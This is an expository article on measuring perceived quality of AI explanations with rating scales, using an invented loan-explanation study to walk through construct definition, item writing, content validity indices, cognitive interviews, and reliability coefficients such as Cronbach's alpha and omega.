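# Measuring how good people find AI explanations: rating scales, their reliability and validity, and the people who fill them in

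## What the questionnaires measure

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods for giving people reasons for, or an account of, an AI system's output. An explanation may be a sentence, a chart of the factors that most influenced the output, or a set of highlighted words in a text. To compare explanations, researchers who build these methods very often show them to people, ask how far they agree with statements such as "The explanation was clear", and report the average answer as the quality of the explanation. Working out what conclusions such an average can support is a problem in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement.

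In an invented study, a bank uses a machine-learning model to screen loan applications, and a research team has built two ways of explaining a refusal. Explanation A is a short paragraph naming the two or three factors that counted most against the applicant. Explanation B is a bar chart of every factor the model used. The team recruits 200 people through an online panel, randomly assigns 100 to each explanation, and gives everyone a fictional refusal to read. The participants then rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four are about clarity ("I could follow the explanation easily") and four are about usefulness ("The explanation would help me decide what to do next"). Explanation A averages 3.9 and explanation B averages 3.5. The team wants to report that explanation A is better.

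### Four meanings of "explanation quality"

"Better" could mean at least four things here, and the questionnaire bears directly on only one of them.

A better explanation could be a more faithful one, meaning that it reflects more accurately how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that reads well but does not reflect how the model made the prediction. In the loan study, Explanation A might name the applicant's debts when the model had relied mainly on the postcode, and participants could not tell. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using any human judgement to test faithfulness,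 because people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. One relevant test is to erase the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether the model's decision changes.

"Better" could also mean better in the eyes of independent experts. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, call this goodness, which someone judges beforehand and out of context by looking at the explanation as a piece of text or graphics. They supply a checklist of yes/no questions and say that, in a proper experiment, people who did not build the system would fill it in. The checklist is cheap because it needs no participants. It is less clear how consistently different judges would answer it, and XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page in an online toolkit for XAI researchers, lists the lack of reliability data as a limitation.

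Hoffman and colleagues distinguish goodness from satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. They measure satisfaction after people have worked with the system and received its explanations. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, also separate the two, because satisfaction is relative to a task, is judged by the user who performs it, and can be measured only after the task is over. Hoffman and colleagues' goodness checklist and their eight-item satisfaction questionnaire, which *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used, cover nearly the same topics in nearly the same words. The wording is therefore a poor guide to which of the two a study measured, and a reader has to check who answered and when.

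The loan study is an awkward case by that standard. It measures perceived explanation quality, meaning how good an explanation seems to the person who received it, because its participants are laypeople giving their own reactions. But they had very little context, since each had read one fictional letter and none had dealt with the bank.

Such ratings also depend on who receives the explanation and which case it explains. Dodge and Burnett imagine a scientist who explains quantum computing well to a colleague and then gives a child the same explanation. The child's poor rating would reflect how badly the explanation suited the audience. Dodge and Burnett also describe a template that justified the prediction "likely to reoffend" by reporting the percentage of similar people in the training data who had reoffended. The figure was 61% in one case and 25% in another, and the lower figure undercuts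 the prediction. Users would presumably rate those two explanations very differently, although the same method produced both. In the loan study, a single well-chosen refusal could raise the ratings of either format.

Finally, an explanation can be better because it helps people understand the decision, catch a mistake in it, or judge sensibly whether to reapply. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) distinguishes between evaluating explanations in real-world use, with people on simpler tasks, and by formal proxies without people. For the loan explanations, real-world use would mean having applicants use them to contest their own refusals. A simpler task could ask laypeople to predict what the model will decide about the next applicant.

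Success on such tasks would not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct outputs and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether the explanation helps users achieve their goal) as complementary dimensions that each need a separate evaluation.

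### From answers to a score

A Likert item is one statement that people rate from disagree to agree. The name comes from Rensis Likert, who introduced the technique in 1932. A Likert scale combines several such items into one score. The possible answers to an item are its response format. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) examined how these questionnaires are used in research on human–robot interaction and found that researchers often confuse the terms. Some report a "five-item Likert scale" when they used one statement with five possible answers. The loan study has eight items, a five-point response format and two intended scales of four items each.

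A participant who answers 4, 5, 3 and 4 on the clarity items has a sum of 16 and a mean of 4.0. The two carry the same information, but the mean is easier to read because it stays on the original 1 to 5 scale. The team computes a usefulness score in the same way and then averages over the participants in each group. Adding answers assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, but strictly the answers only give an order. The overall figures of 3.9 and 3.5 pool all eight items, which makes sense only if clarity and usefulness are aspects of the same quality.

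Two statistical ideas are necessary for nearly everything that follows. Variance describes how spread out a set of scores is: take each score's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares. For scores of 3, 4 and 5 the squared distances are 1, 0 and 1, so the variance is about 0.67. (Software usually divides by one less than the number of people, which hardly matters with 200.)

Correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If participants who give an explanation above-average clarity scores also tend to give it above-average usefulness scores, the two scores correlate positively. Scores can correlate perfectly even when their levels differ, as usefulness scores of 2, 3 and 4 do with clarity scores of 3, 4 and 5.

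Schrum and colleagues give two reasons for combining several items. A single statement often captures only one aspect of an attitude, and random error tends to average out. Such error arises when, for example, people misread a statement or hesitate between 3 and 4 and pick one. Suppose that participants' settled opinions about clarity have a variance of 0.8, that each item reflects those opinions equally, and that the random error in each answer also has a variance of 0.8. Half of the variation in a single item is then noise. If the errors are independent, averaging four items cuts the error variance to 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 and leaves the variance of opinions at 0.8, so noise falls to a fifth of the total. Averaging does not reduce errors that push all four answers the same way, such as those caused by a wish to please the researchers.

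### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. In the example just given:

reliability = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

For a single item, the reliability would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.50. A score is valid to the extent that it measures the intended construct, the unobserved attribute that researchers want the items to measure, such as satisfaction with an explanation. The formula for reliability doesn't refer to a construct, so anything that makes people answer consistently raises reliability, including things the researchers never had in mind.

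Student ratings of university teachers show that ratings can be reliable without measuring what they are meant to measure. Universities ask students to rate their teachers on qualities such as clarity, organisation and friendliness, and use the averages in decisions about promotion and dismissal. The ratings are fairly consistent. *A literature review of the research on students' evaluation of teaching* describes an analysis in which students largely agreed with one another about their teachers, though it also describes an earlier study that attributed part of the apparent reliability to inertia in scoring.

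The case for using the ratings has rested on the belief that students learn more from highly rated teachers. The best evidence comes from studies that compare many sections of the same course under different teachers. An influential early synthesis found a correlation of about .43 between ratings and learning. *Conflict of interest explains the size of student evaluation of teaching* (Uttl, Cnudde and White, 2019) reports a later analysis of 97 such studies, which estimated the correlation at .12 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to show large correlations. At that level, ratings and learning share under 2% of their variance (.12 squared). Among studies that adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability, the correlation was −.06, which is not significantly different from zero.

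Some studies do link high teaching ratings to better learning. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016) reviewed studies that measured learning both at the end of a course and in later related courses. The highest-rated teachers contributed most to performance on the end-of-course tests, but students of relatively low-rated teachers did better in the later courses, perhaps because difficulties that help students learn also lower ratings. Even so, *What Did You Learn?*, a 2025 article on medical education, describes the evidence linking high ratings to better learning as poor. The ratings may well be a sound measure of how much students liked the teaching, but they are weak evidence of how much students learned, and closer agreement among the students would not make that evidence stronger.

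Validity therefore depends on how a questionnaire's score is interpreted and used. The clarity score in the loan study might be good evidence of how readable people find a refusal letter but poor evidence of whether they could contest the refusal.

Researchers often skip these checks, at least in the neighbouring field of human–robot interaction. Schrum and colleagues judged that only 3 of 110 papers had applied proper statistical tests to correctly designed Likert scales. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 92% of 889 conference papers that used scales relied on unvalidated custom ones.

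### The three inferences in the loan study

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the measurement theorist Michael Kane's framework, recommends stating the claims and assumptions that link a score to a decision, and then testing them. Kane's steps concern decisions about the person who takes a test. The loan team wants to make a decision about an explanation, and it has to make three inferences to get from a difference of 0.4 points to that decision.

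**From items to construct.** The team must assume that its eight answers reflect perceived clarity and perceived usefulness, and that the two are distinct. Either assumption could be wrong. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and criticised earlier work for separating its constructs poorly. "Understanding", for example, sometimes meant understanding the AI system and sometimes understanding the explanation. A participant can understand every word of explanation A without knowing how the bank's model works. Reliable scales may also fail to measure distinct constructs. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports six "explanation quality" constructs with acceptable reliability, but its statistical tests could not tell most of them apart.

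Even if users find one explanation clearer and more useful than another, it is still an assumption that they understand more or decide better because of it. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations improve a user's mental model of the system (the user's own picture of how it works), which then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), keeps separate measures for each of these stages. One reason for caution about the link is that people may be pleased to receive any explanation at all. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) set out to show that users are more satisfied with an explanation than without one, whatever its quality.

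The 200 people are a convenience sample. The team chose them because they were easy to reach, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included. Random assignment makes the two groups of 100 comparable with each other, apart from chance differences, so it supports the claim that explanation A seemed better than explanation B to people like these. It doesn't make them resemble the applicants the bank turns down. Those applicants have money at stake and know their own finances, and they may want a level of detail that a panel member reading about a fictional refusal would find tiresome.

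## Writing the items and checking their content

Questionnaire developers usually work in a set order. They define the construct, write many more items than they need, edit them, ask experts whether each item is relevant, interview intended users about how they interpret it, run a pilot and cut the items down to a final set. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) describes these as the early stages of a nine-step process whose later stages are mostly statistical. The early stages matter because the statistics can only describe answers to the questions asked. If none of the loan study's clarity items asks about layout, no coefficient will show that layout is missing.

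Researchers tend to rush writing items and checking their content. *Content Validation Guidelines* (Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues, 2019) suggests that scholars of organisational behaviour pay less attention to content than to reliability and factor structure. Saad and colleagues offer a guideline for robotics questionnaires, with 13 questions about how the developers worked. A scale earns a point when its paper gives some relevant information about a step, so a high score is better evidence that the developers took the steps than that they took them well.

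### Defining the construct

A definition has to state what the construct excludes. The loan team might define perceived clarity as how easy a reader finds the explanation to follow. This excludes how well the reader understands the bank's model, whether they agree with the refusal, and what they think of the bank. The team might define perceived usefulness as how much the reader expects the explanation to help them decide what to do next, which excludes whether that decision would turn out well.

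Boateng and colleagues warn that a scale can cover too little of its construct or measure something outside it. Four clarity items about vocabulary, for example, would cover too little if explanation B's main problem were a crowded chart. An item about whether the letter was polite would raise the clarity score of a polite but confusing explanation.

*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for how well people feel they understand a feature, meaning an input to a model, such as an applicant's debt. Its definition of understanding covers what the feature means and why someone might use it to predict the outcome, but not whether it causes the outcome. A focus-group participant wanted to add whether the feature was fair, and the use of postcodes in mortgage decisions came up in the discussion. The researchers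 thought the concern was valid but left fairness out because it is not part of understanding.

### Writing and editing the pool

Boateng and colleagues recommend drawing items from theory and existing questionnaires, and also from interviews or focus groups with the people concerned. They advise starting with at least twice as many items as the final scale will have, and mention others who recommend five times as many. The loan study's eight-item scale would therefore start from a pool of 16 to 40 items. The pool should include some items at the edge of the definition, since later steps will remove those that don't belong. Rossberg and colleagues kept near-duplicates, such as "would impact the outcome" and "would change the outcome", to compare how the wordings performed.

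Editing removes the faults that are visible on the page. These are some invented drafts for the loan study:

| Draft item | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation was clear and useful. | Double-barrelled: someone who found it clear but useless has no right answer. | Two separate items |
| The explanation helpfully set out the bank's reasons. | Leading: the wording assumes that it helped. | I could tell which reasons the bank was giving. |
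| The feature attributions were intelligible. | Jargon | I understood what each factor in the explanation meant. |
| The explanation included every factor that mattered. | The reader cannot know. | The explanation gave me as much detail as I wanted. |
| The explanation accurately showed how the model decided. | The reader cannot know. | None: test this on the model. |

The last two faults are the easiest to overlook in XAI, because researchers very much want to know about accuracy and completeness. Boateng and colleagues list, among the essential conditions for a good item, that respondents have the information they need to answer it. The loan participants cannot see the model, so a person who has seen only explanation A cannot tell that it leaves out most of the factors. People will answer anyway, presumably from how thorough or convincing the text looked. Adding "seemed" makes the item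 answerable ("The explanation seemed complete"), provided the team reports the result as an impression of completeness.

### Response options and reversed items

Boateng and colleagues cite evidence that scales with two or three points are less reliable than those with five to seven, and that reliability levels off after seven. They recommend five points when the options run from none of a quality to a lot of it, and seven when they run between two opposites. The loan study's options run from disagreement to agreement, so this advice favours seven. Using five would probably lose little once the team combines items, because the sum of four five-point answers can take 17 different values.

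The labels deserve as much thought as the number of points. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, tested draft items on a seven-point format and noticed that some people described a neutral opinion in words but chose 5. They then gave every point a verbal label, using labels that earlier research had found to be roughly equally spaced, which helps to justify averaging the answers. But a neutral person could truthfully choose "do not agree", even though it sits between "strongly disagree" and "somewhat disagree".

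A midpoint such as "neither agree nor disagree" lets people with a neutral opinion report it. Without one they must pick a side, which adds random error. But people also choose the midpoint when they did not understand the item, have no opinion or would rather not think about it, and they are all scored as neutral. A "don't know" option separates some of these people out, but it produces missing answers and gives anyone who is hurrying another way to avoid thinking about the item. The loan items ask about people's own reactions, so few participants should have a good reason not to know. It would make sense to offer "don't know" in the pilot, rewrite any item where people choose it often, and drop the option from the main study.

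Reversed items address a different problem, which is that some people agree with almost anything. "I had to reread the explanation to make sense of it" is reversed, because agreement indicates low clarity. On a five-point format, the team would score it as 6 minus the answer. Someone who ticks 5 throughout gets a clarity score of 5.0 if all four items are positive, but (5 + 5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3.0 if two are reversed. Automatic agreement then no longer inflates the average, and the team can spot it from the contradictory answers.

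But careful people also make mistakes on reversed items. After a run of positive statements, a reader may miss the change of direction, and a double negative such as "The explanation was not unclear" would confuse almost anyone. Reversed items can also form a separate factor that reflects their wording more than the construct. If the loan team uses them, it should reverse the meaning with an ordinary word such as "confusing", avoid "not", and check in interviews that people notice the reversal.

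### Asking experts about relevance

Experts can judge whether each item belongs to the construct as the team has defined it. Boateng and colleagues say a panel typically has five to seven people, who should be independent of those who wrote the items. Suppose the loan team recruits eight experts, including XAI researchers, questionnaire designers and debt advisers.

One common method comes from a 1975 paper by C. H. Lawshe. Each expert calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio (CVR) is then:

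CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2)

Here n_e is the number of experts who call the item essential and N is the size of the panel. If seven of the eight experts call "I could follow the explanation easily" essential, the ratio is (7 − 4) / 4 = 0.75. With six it is 0.50, with four it is 0, and with none it is −1.

A ratio above zero means that more than half the panel agreed, but a small panel can produce a majority by chance. *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014) gives the number of votes an item needs to rule out chance at the conventional 5% level. The calculation in effect treats each expert's vote as a coin toss. With eight tosses, the probability of seven or more heads is 0.035 (9 of 256 equally likely outcomes), and the probability of six or more is 0.145 (37 of 256). An item therefore needs seven votes from a panel of eight. It needs nine from a panel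 of ten, and panels of five, six or seven must be unanimous.

Published studies sometimes quote a threshold of 0.62 for ten experts, from Lawshe's original table. One example is *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric evaluation of the artificial intelligence learning intention scale*, which concerns students of the medical sciences. In practice this is the same rule, since an item still needs nine votes out of ten: eight give a ratio of 0.60 and nine give 0.80. The coin toss is only a rough model of guessing, as Ayre and Scally acknowledge, because Lawshe's experts choose among three answers. The word "essential" is a more practical difficulty, because when four items are meant to be interchangeable signs of the same opinion, an expert could reasonably say that none of them is essential.

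The content validity index measures relevance instead. Experts rate each item from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant), and the item-level index (I-CVI) is the proportion who choose 3 or 4. *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) suggests that an I-CVI of .78 or higher, from three or more experts, is evidence of good content validity. With eight experts, at least seven must again choose 3 or 4, since six would give .75. With three experts, all must do so. That would happen by chance one time in eight if each expert were equally likely to rate the item as relevant or not, so a panel this small provides weak evidence even when it agrees.

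Invented ratings for the four clarity items show how the scale-level indices work:

| Clarity item | Experts choosing 3 or 4 | I-CVI |
|---|---|---|
| I could follow the explanation easily. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| I understood what each factor in the explanation meant. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| The explanation was well organised. | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| I could find the main reason quickly. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

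One scale-level index, S-CVI/Ave, is the average of the item-level values: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.875 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.91. The other, S-CVI/UA, is the proportion of items that every expert rated 3 or 4: 2 / 4 = 0.50. *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, which describes an assessment system for people with dementia, gives 0.8 as the acceptable standard for both. The clarity scale meets this standard on S-CVI/Ave but falls well short on S-CVI/UA.

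A paper that reports "a content validity index of .91" without naming the method is therefore hard to interpret. *The content validity index* (2006) found that nursing researchers were using both methods and that it was not always possible to tell which one a paper had used. The universal-agreement version also becomes harder to satisfy as the panel grows, so a team that consulted more experts would tend to get a lower score. If each expert independently has a 90% chance of calling a good item relevant, five experts will all do so 59% of the time and ten only 35% of the time.

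Experts rate only the items they are given, so a set that misses half the construct can still score 1.00 on all these indices, and the gap may go unnoticed unless someone asks what is missing. A high relevance rating also doesn't show that an item belongs to one construct and not its neighbour. If asked about both, experts might rate "I could tell which reasons the bank was giving" as highly relevant to clarity and to usefulness. Colquitt and colleagues therefore distinguish correspondence, which means that an item matches the definition of its own construct, from distinctiveness, which means that it does not match the definitions of others. They provide criteria for two existing methods, one in which judges sort items under the definitions they fit best and one in which judges rate each item against several definitions.

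Experts can also disagree with the people the questionnaire is for. *Capturing quality of life in pouch anal and vaginal fistula* describes a questionnaire for patients with a painful and private condition. Two items scored below .78 when eight experts rated them, but the developers kept them because patients had given them high priority in interviews. That seems right for a questionnaire about the patients' own experience, and people who receive an explanation are likewise the authority on how good they find it.

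### Interviewing readers and running a pilot

In a cognitive interview, a person from the intended audience answers a draft item and explains how they reached their answer. The interviewer may ask them to think aloud, to put the item in their own words or to answer follow-up questions. *Validation of the DigCompThExO questionnaire for assessing exercise therapists' competences* links these techniques to four stages of answering: understanding the item, retrieving relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing a response.

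Each stage can go wrong in ways that experts would be unlikely to notice. One person might read "I could follow the explanation" as "I could follow its advice". Another might forget the letter by the sixth item and answer from a general feeling about banks. A third might disagree that the explanation would help them decide what to do next because they would never apply for a loan. The team would then have to either reword that item ("If I had applied for this loan, ...") or recruit people who do apply for loans.

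Boateng and colleagues recommend 5 to 15 interviews over two or three rounds, with interviewees who reflect the range of people the survey will reach. Revised items need testing again, because new wording can introduce new misunderstandings. *Development and validation of the "Adjustment Disorder Scale for Medically Ill Patients"* describes a distress scale that needed five rounds of seven interviews before its developers were satisfied.

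A pilot then tests the items with more people under more realistic conditions. Rossberg and colleagues consulted six experts and two focus groups (five laypeople in total), then asked 89 people to comment on every item. The most common complaint was that items were too long and used difficult words. The researchers simplified the wording and removed three items. They suggest that anonymity helps here, since people in a room with the researchers may be inclined to agree with them.

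The team makes the final cuts after collecting ratings from a larger sample. Boateng and colleagues treat an item's correlating below .30 with the other items as a possible reason to delete it, because it may be measuring something else. When two items correlate very highly, one of them can also be cut because it adds little. Choosing items by correlation alone is risky, because "The explanation was clear", "The explanation was easy to understand" and "The explanation was understandable" would correlate highly but cover only a very small part of perceived clarity. Boateng and colleagues advise developing the scale on one sample and testing it on another, since items chosen because they performed well in one group usually perform a little worse in the next.

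### Building the perceived-predictability scale

Schuff and colleagues followed nearly all of these steps and published enough detail for others to judge the result. Their construct is perceived system predictability, or how well users feel they can predict what a system will do. They first asked 20 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, what "understanding an AI system" meant to them. Most mentioned predictability without being prompted. Another 20 described what it means to feel able to predict an AI system's behaviour. One said that the same input should always produce the same output, and that the system would become more predictable with experience.

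The researchers saw two ideas in that answer and connected them to the theory of uncertainty. Aleatory predictability concerns whether the system behaves consistently or randomly, and epistemic predictability concerns whether the user has seen enough of its behaviour. They added effective predictability, the overall sense of being able to tell what the system will do, and wrote 60 items from the interviews and the theory.

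Item pools need pruning, as two items from this one show. "I know if the system is biased" is about something most users cannot find out, and "I have a comfortable feeling of knowing" could refer to almost anything. Six researchers in AI, language processing and human–computer interaction rated each item for relevance and clarity and added written comments. Schuff and colleagues then removed eight items as irrelevant and 13 as unclear, reworded five and added one, which left 40. They report these counts but no content validity index, so readers cannot tell how closely the experts agreed.

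The cognitive interviews took place in writing. Twenty crowdworkers saw the predictions of a hypothetical system, rated every item, rephrased it in their own words and explained their answer. The researchers dropped 15 items, added one, and reduced the pool to 16 by merging similar items and discussing the rest. After labelling all seven response points, they interviewed five more people and reduced the pool to 12. Written interviews are quick and cheap, but researchers can't ask a follow-up question when an answer is puzzling.

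For the validation study, 200 crowdworkers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each saw examples from one of five versions of a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. The versions differed in how many examples they showed and how consistent the system was. Participants predicted the output for three new shapes, so that they had to engage with the system's logic, and then rated the 12 items in random order.

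Schuff and colleagues used these ratings to cut the scale to six items, two for each of the three kinds of predictability. They removed two items because each correlated above .85 with another item. They removed two more because each meant much the same as a neighbouring item, and one of these also used more complicated words. They dropped a fifth because it was worse than all the others at separating high scorers from low scorers, and a sixth because it did not fit clearly into any of the three kinds.

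The six remaining items had an average correlation of .80 with one another. Cronbach's alpha and omega, which both estimate the reliability of a score made from several items, were both .961. For the two-item subscales, the researchers used the Spearman–Brown coefficient, which estimates reliability from the correlation between two items, and obtained .908 (epistemic), .889 (aleatory) and .881 (effective).

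They also compared two accounts of what lies behind the answers. In one, a single factor, meaning an unobserved variable inferred from items that correlate, explains all six items. In the other there are three related factors. Confirmatory factor analysis checks how closely each account reproduces the relationships among the items in the data:

| Measure | One factor | Three factors | Conventional standard |
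|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (p) | 12.67 (.18) | 7.14 (.31) | p above .05 |
| RMSEA (90% interval) | .045 (.000–.098) | .031 (.000–.101) | .06 or lower |
| SRMR | .010 | .008 | .08 or lower |
| CFI | .997 | .999 | .95 or higher |
| TLI | .995 | .998 | .95 or higher |
| AIC | 3354.0 | 3354.5 | Lower is better |
| BIC | 3393.6 | 3404.0 | Lower is better |

The one-factor and three-factor models both fit well. The three-factor model fits slightly better, but AIC and BIC, which penalise complexity, favour the one-factor model. The three subscales correlated between .88 and .90, and Schuff and colleagues conclude that averaging all six items is justified. They keep the three-part version for cases where the parts might diverge, such as when someone has long used an erratic system. These data offer little support for separate subscale scores. The three-factor model estimates a slightly negative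 variance (−0.09) for what is distinctive about effective predictability. A true variance cannot be negative, and the estimate is close enough to zero to suggest that effective predictability has nothing distinctive about it.

The scores also differed between versions of the system that should differ in predictability, which is evidence of known-groups validity. The version a person saw accounted for 25% of the variance in scores, and people rated the most predictable version about two points higher than the most random one on the seven-point scale. Six of the ten pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. The evidence that the scale responds to epistemic predictability is weaker, because doubling the number of examples raised the average score by only half a point, which was not significant.

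Reliability may be lower elsewhere. The six items were selected and tested using the same 200 people, which tends to inflate the estimate. The five versions also produced a wide spread of opinions, and reliability rises when real differences make up more of the variation. In a second experiment with 200 participants and a different system, alpha was .874. All six items are positively worded, so a habit of agreeing would raise both the scores and their consistency.

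One surviving item, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", is a problem for anyone using the scale to evaluate explanations. It counts towards aleatory predictability, although a person can know the reasons for past decisions without being able to predict the next one. Explanations are meant to give reasons, so an explanation could raise ratings on this item even if the system felt no more predictable.

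## Testing internal consistency

The loan team cannot see the random error in its participants' answers, so it has to estimate reliability indirectly. It could ask the same 200 people to fill in the questionnaire twice, but this costs money and some would remember their first answers. Most researchers give the questionnaire once and measure internal consistency, the degree to which the items of a scale vary together across respondents. If people who agree strongly with one clarity item also tend to agree strongly with the other three, their answers are probably not just random error.

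### How alpha works

The usual coefficient is Cronbach's alpha. Earlier researchers often split a test into halves and correlated the two half-scores, but different splits gave different results. *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests* (Cronbach, 1951) showed that alpha, a more general version of an existing formula, is the average of the coefficients from every possible split. On a ten-item morale questionnaire with 200 respondents, the 126 possible splits gave coefficients from .61 to .80, and alpha was .715.

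The formula relies on covariance, which is the correlation between two items multiplied by both of their standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the square root of a variance.) The variance of a total score equals the variances of its items plus twice the covariance of every pair. If the items have nothing in common, the covariances are zero and the item variances account for the whole total. Alpha measures how far the total variance exceeds that:

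alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

Here k is the number of items. The part in brackets is the share of total variance that comes from covariances. Even with identical items, this share can reach only (k − 1) / k, because the items' own variances always make up part of the total. Multiplying by k / (k − 1) therefore lets alpha reach 1.

In the earlier clarity example, settled opinions and random error each contributed 0.8 to the variance of an answer. Each of the four items therefore has a variance of 1.6, and each of the six pairs has a covariance of 0.8, because the items share only the opinions. The item variances add up to 6.4, and the variance of the summed score is 6.4 + 2 × 6 × 0.8 = 16. Alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 6.4 / 16) = .80. This matches the reliability calculated earlier from the error variance, which a real team would not know.

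When all items have the same variance, the formula simplifies to one that needs only r, the mean correlation between items:

standardised alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Cortina (1993) considers standardised alpha appropriate only if researchers standardise the items before adding them up. If they add up the raw answers, they should use ordinary Cronbach's alpha, although the two give similar results when the items have similar variances.

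The standardised version makes the effect of length easy to see:

| Number of items | Alpha if the mean correlation is .50 | Mean correlation needed for an alpha of .70 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | .80 | .37 |
| 8 | .89 | .23 |
| 18 | .95 | .11 |

Adding similar items to a scale makes it more reliable, but it doesn't make the items more alike. To measure how alike they are, Cronbach suggested using the mean correlation between items, which does not depend on the scale's length.

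### Two constructs in one score

Suppose the loan team's eight items correlate as follows:

| | Another clarity item | Another usefulness item |
|---|---|---|
| **A clarity item** | .6 | .2 |
| **A usefulness item** | .2 | .6 |

Twelve pairs of items fall within a group and 16 fall between groups, so the mean correlation is (12 × .6 + 16 × .2) / 28 = .371. Alpha for all eight items is 8 × .371 / (1 + 7 × .371) = .83. Many papers would report this as evidence that the eight items form a good scale of "explanation quality", although the items fall into two groups.

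There are 35 ways to divide eight items into two halves of four. In 18 of them, each half has two clarity items and two usefulness items, and the split-half coefficient is .89. In 16, each half has three items of one kind and one of the other, and the coefficient is .78. Only one split separates the clarity items from the usefulness items, and its coefficient is .44. Alpha is the average of the 35 coefficients, so the one split that exposes the problem hardly affects it.

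Omega, which the statistician Roderick McDonald proposed, separates the sources of the variance instead of averaging over them. It requires a factor model, and whether a given model fits the answers is a matter for factor analysis. In the invented matrix the sources are easy to work out by hand. Give each item a variance of 1. A general factor behind all eight items can account for .2 of that variance, since even unlike items correlate .2. A factor specific to clarity or usefulness accounts for another .4, and the last .4 belongs to the single item, mostly as error. In the total score these parts add up to:

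| Source | Contribution to total variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 8² × .2 = 12.8 | .44 |
| Clarity and usefulness factors | 2 × 4² × .4 = 12.8 | .44 |
| Single items | 8 × .4 = 3.2 | .11 |
| Total | 28.8 | 1.00 |

Omega total is the share of variation in the eight-item score that comes from anything the items have in common, rather than from item-level noise, which here is (12.8 + 12.8) / 28.8 = .89. Omega hierarchical is the share due to the general factor alone, or 12.8 / 28.8 = .44. A team that wants to call the score "overall explanation quality" needs omega hierarchical, and here the general factor accounts for less than half of the variation. For their six-item perceived-predictability scale, Schuff and colleagues report an omega total of .967 and an omega hierarchical of .894, so a total score makes much more sense there.

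Alpha cannot show the difference because it depends on the average covariance, not on how the covariances are arranged. Eight items that all correlated .37 with one another would also have an alpha of .83, but both omegas would be .83 too. A long enough scale can have a fairly high alpha even if its dimensions are unrelated. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of symptom scales, repeats a calculation by Cortina for three independent dimensions whose items correlate .30 within each dimension. Alpha is .28 with six items and .64 with 18.

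Cronbach knew this, and showed that alpha normally falls between the share due to the main factor and the share due to all common factors, as .83 does here. In one of his examples, a general factor accounts for 9% of each item's variance, and one of two group factors accounts for another 50%. The general factor never accounts for more than about 26% of the variance in the total score, however many items the test has, yet with 100 items alpha would be .98. He advised dividing a test that contains distinct subtests before using the formula. The loan team would then report two alphas of .86, one for clarity and one for usefulness. The two scores correlate only .29, which is a good reason to report them separately.

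### The case for alpha

Alpha equals reliability only if every item reflects people's settled opinions equally strongly. *Thanks coefficient alpha, we'll take it from here* (2018) calls alpha's assumptions unrealistic and says that violating them often makes measures look less reliable than they are. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, reply that alpha is still worth using as a lower bound. They say that alpha in the population is never higher than reliability, and is close to it when the items measure roughly one thing.

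Alpha is often only slightly lower than omega. If four items correlate .9, .7, .7 and .5 with the opinion behind them, omega is .80 and alpha is .79. Sijtsma and Pfadt think a slightly low figure gives some protection against optimism, since researchers and test publishers have an interest in reporting high ones. This seems a reasonable defence of alpha for a four-item clarity score. Sijtsma and Pfadt also cite simulations in which two other lower bounds, chosen to come closer to reliability, overestimated it in 78% to 100% of samples.

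When the items have little in common, the bound can be far below the score's actual reliability. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up people's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Each would change little if measured again, so the total would be very reliable, but its alpha would be close to zero. A low alpha therefore doesn't prove that a score is mostly noise.

Critics also say that alpha can be too high, because errors such as a habit of agreeing affect several answers at once. Sijtsma and Pfadt answer that alpha is based on classical test theory, in which reliability means repeatability. Any influence that would recur if the same group took the same test under the same conditions therefore counts as part of the true score, even if the researchers didn't want to measure it. The critics want reliability to mean the share of variance due to the intended attribute, which is also a coherent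 definition.

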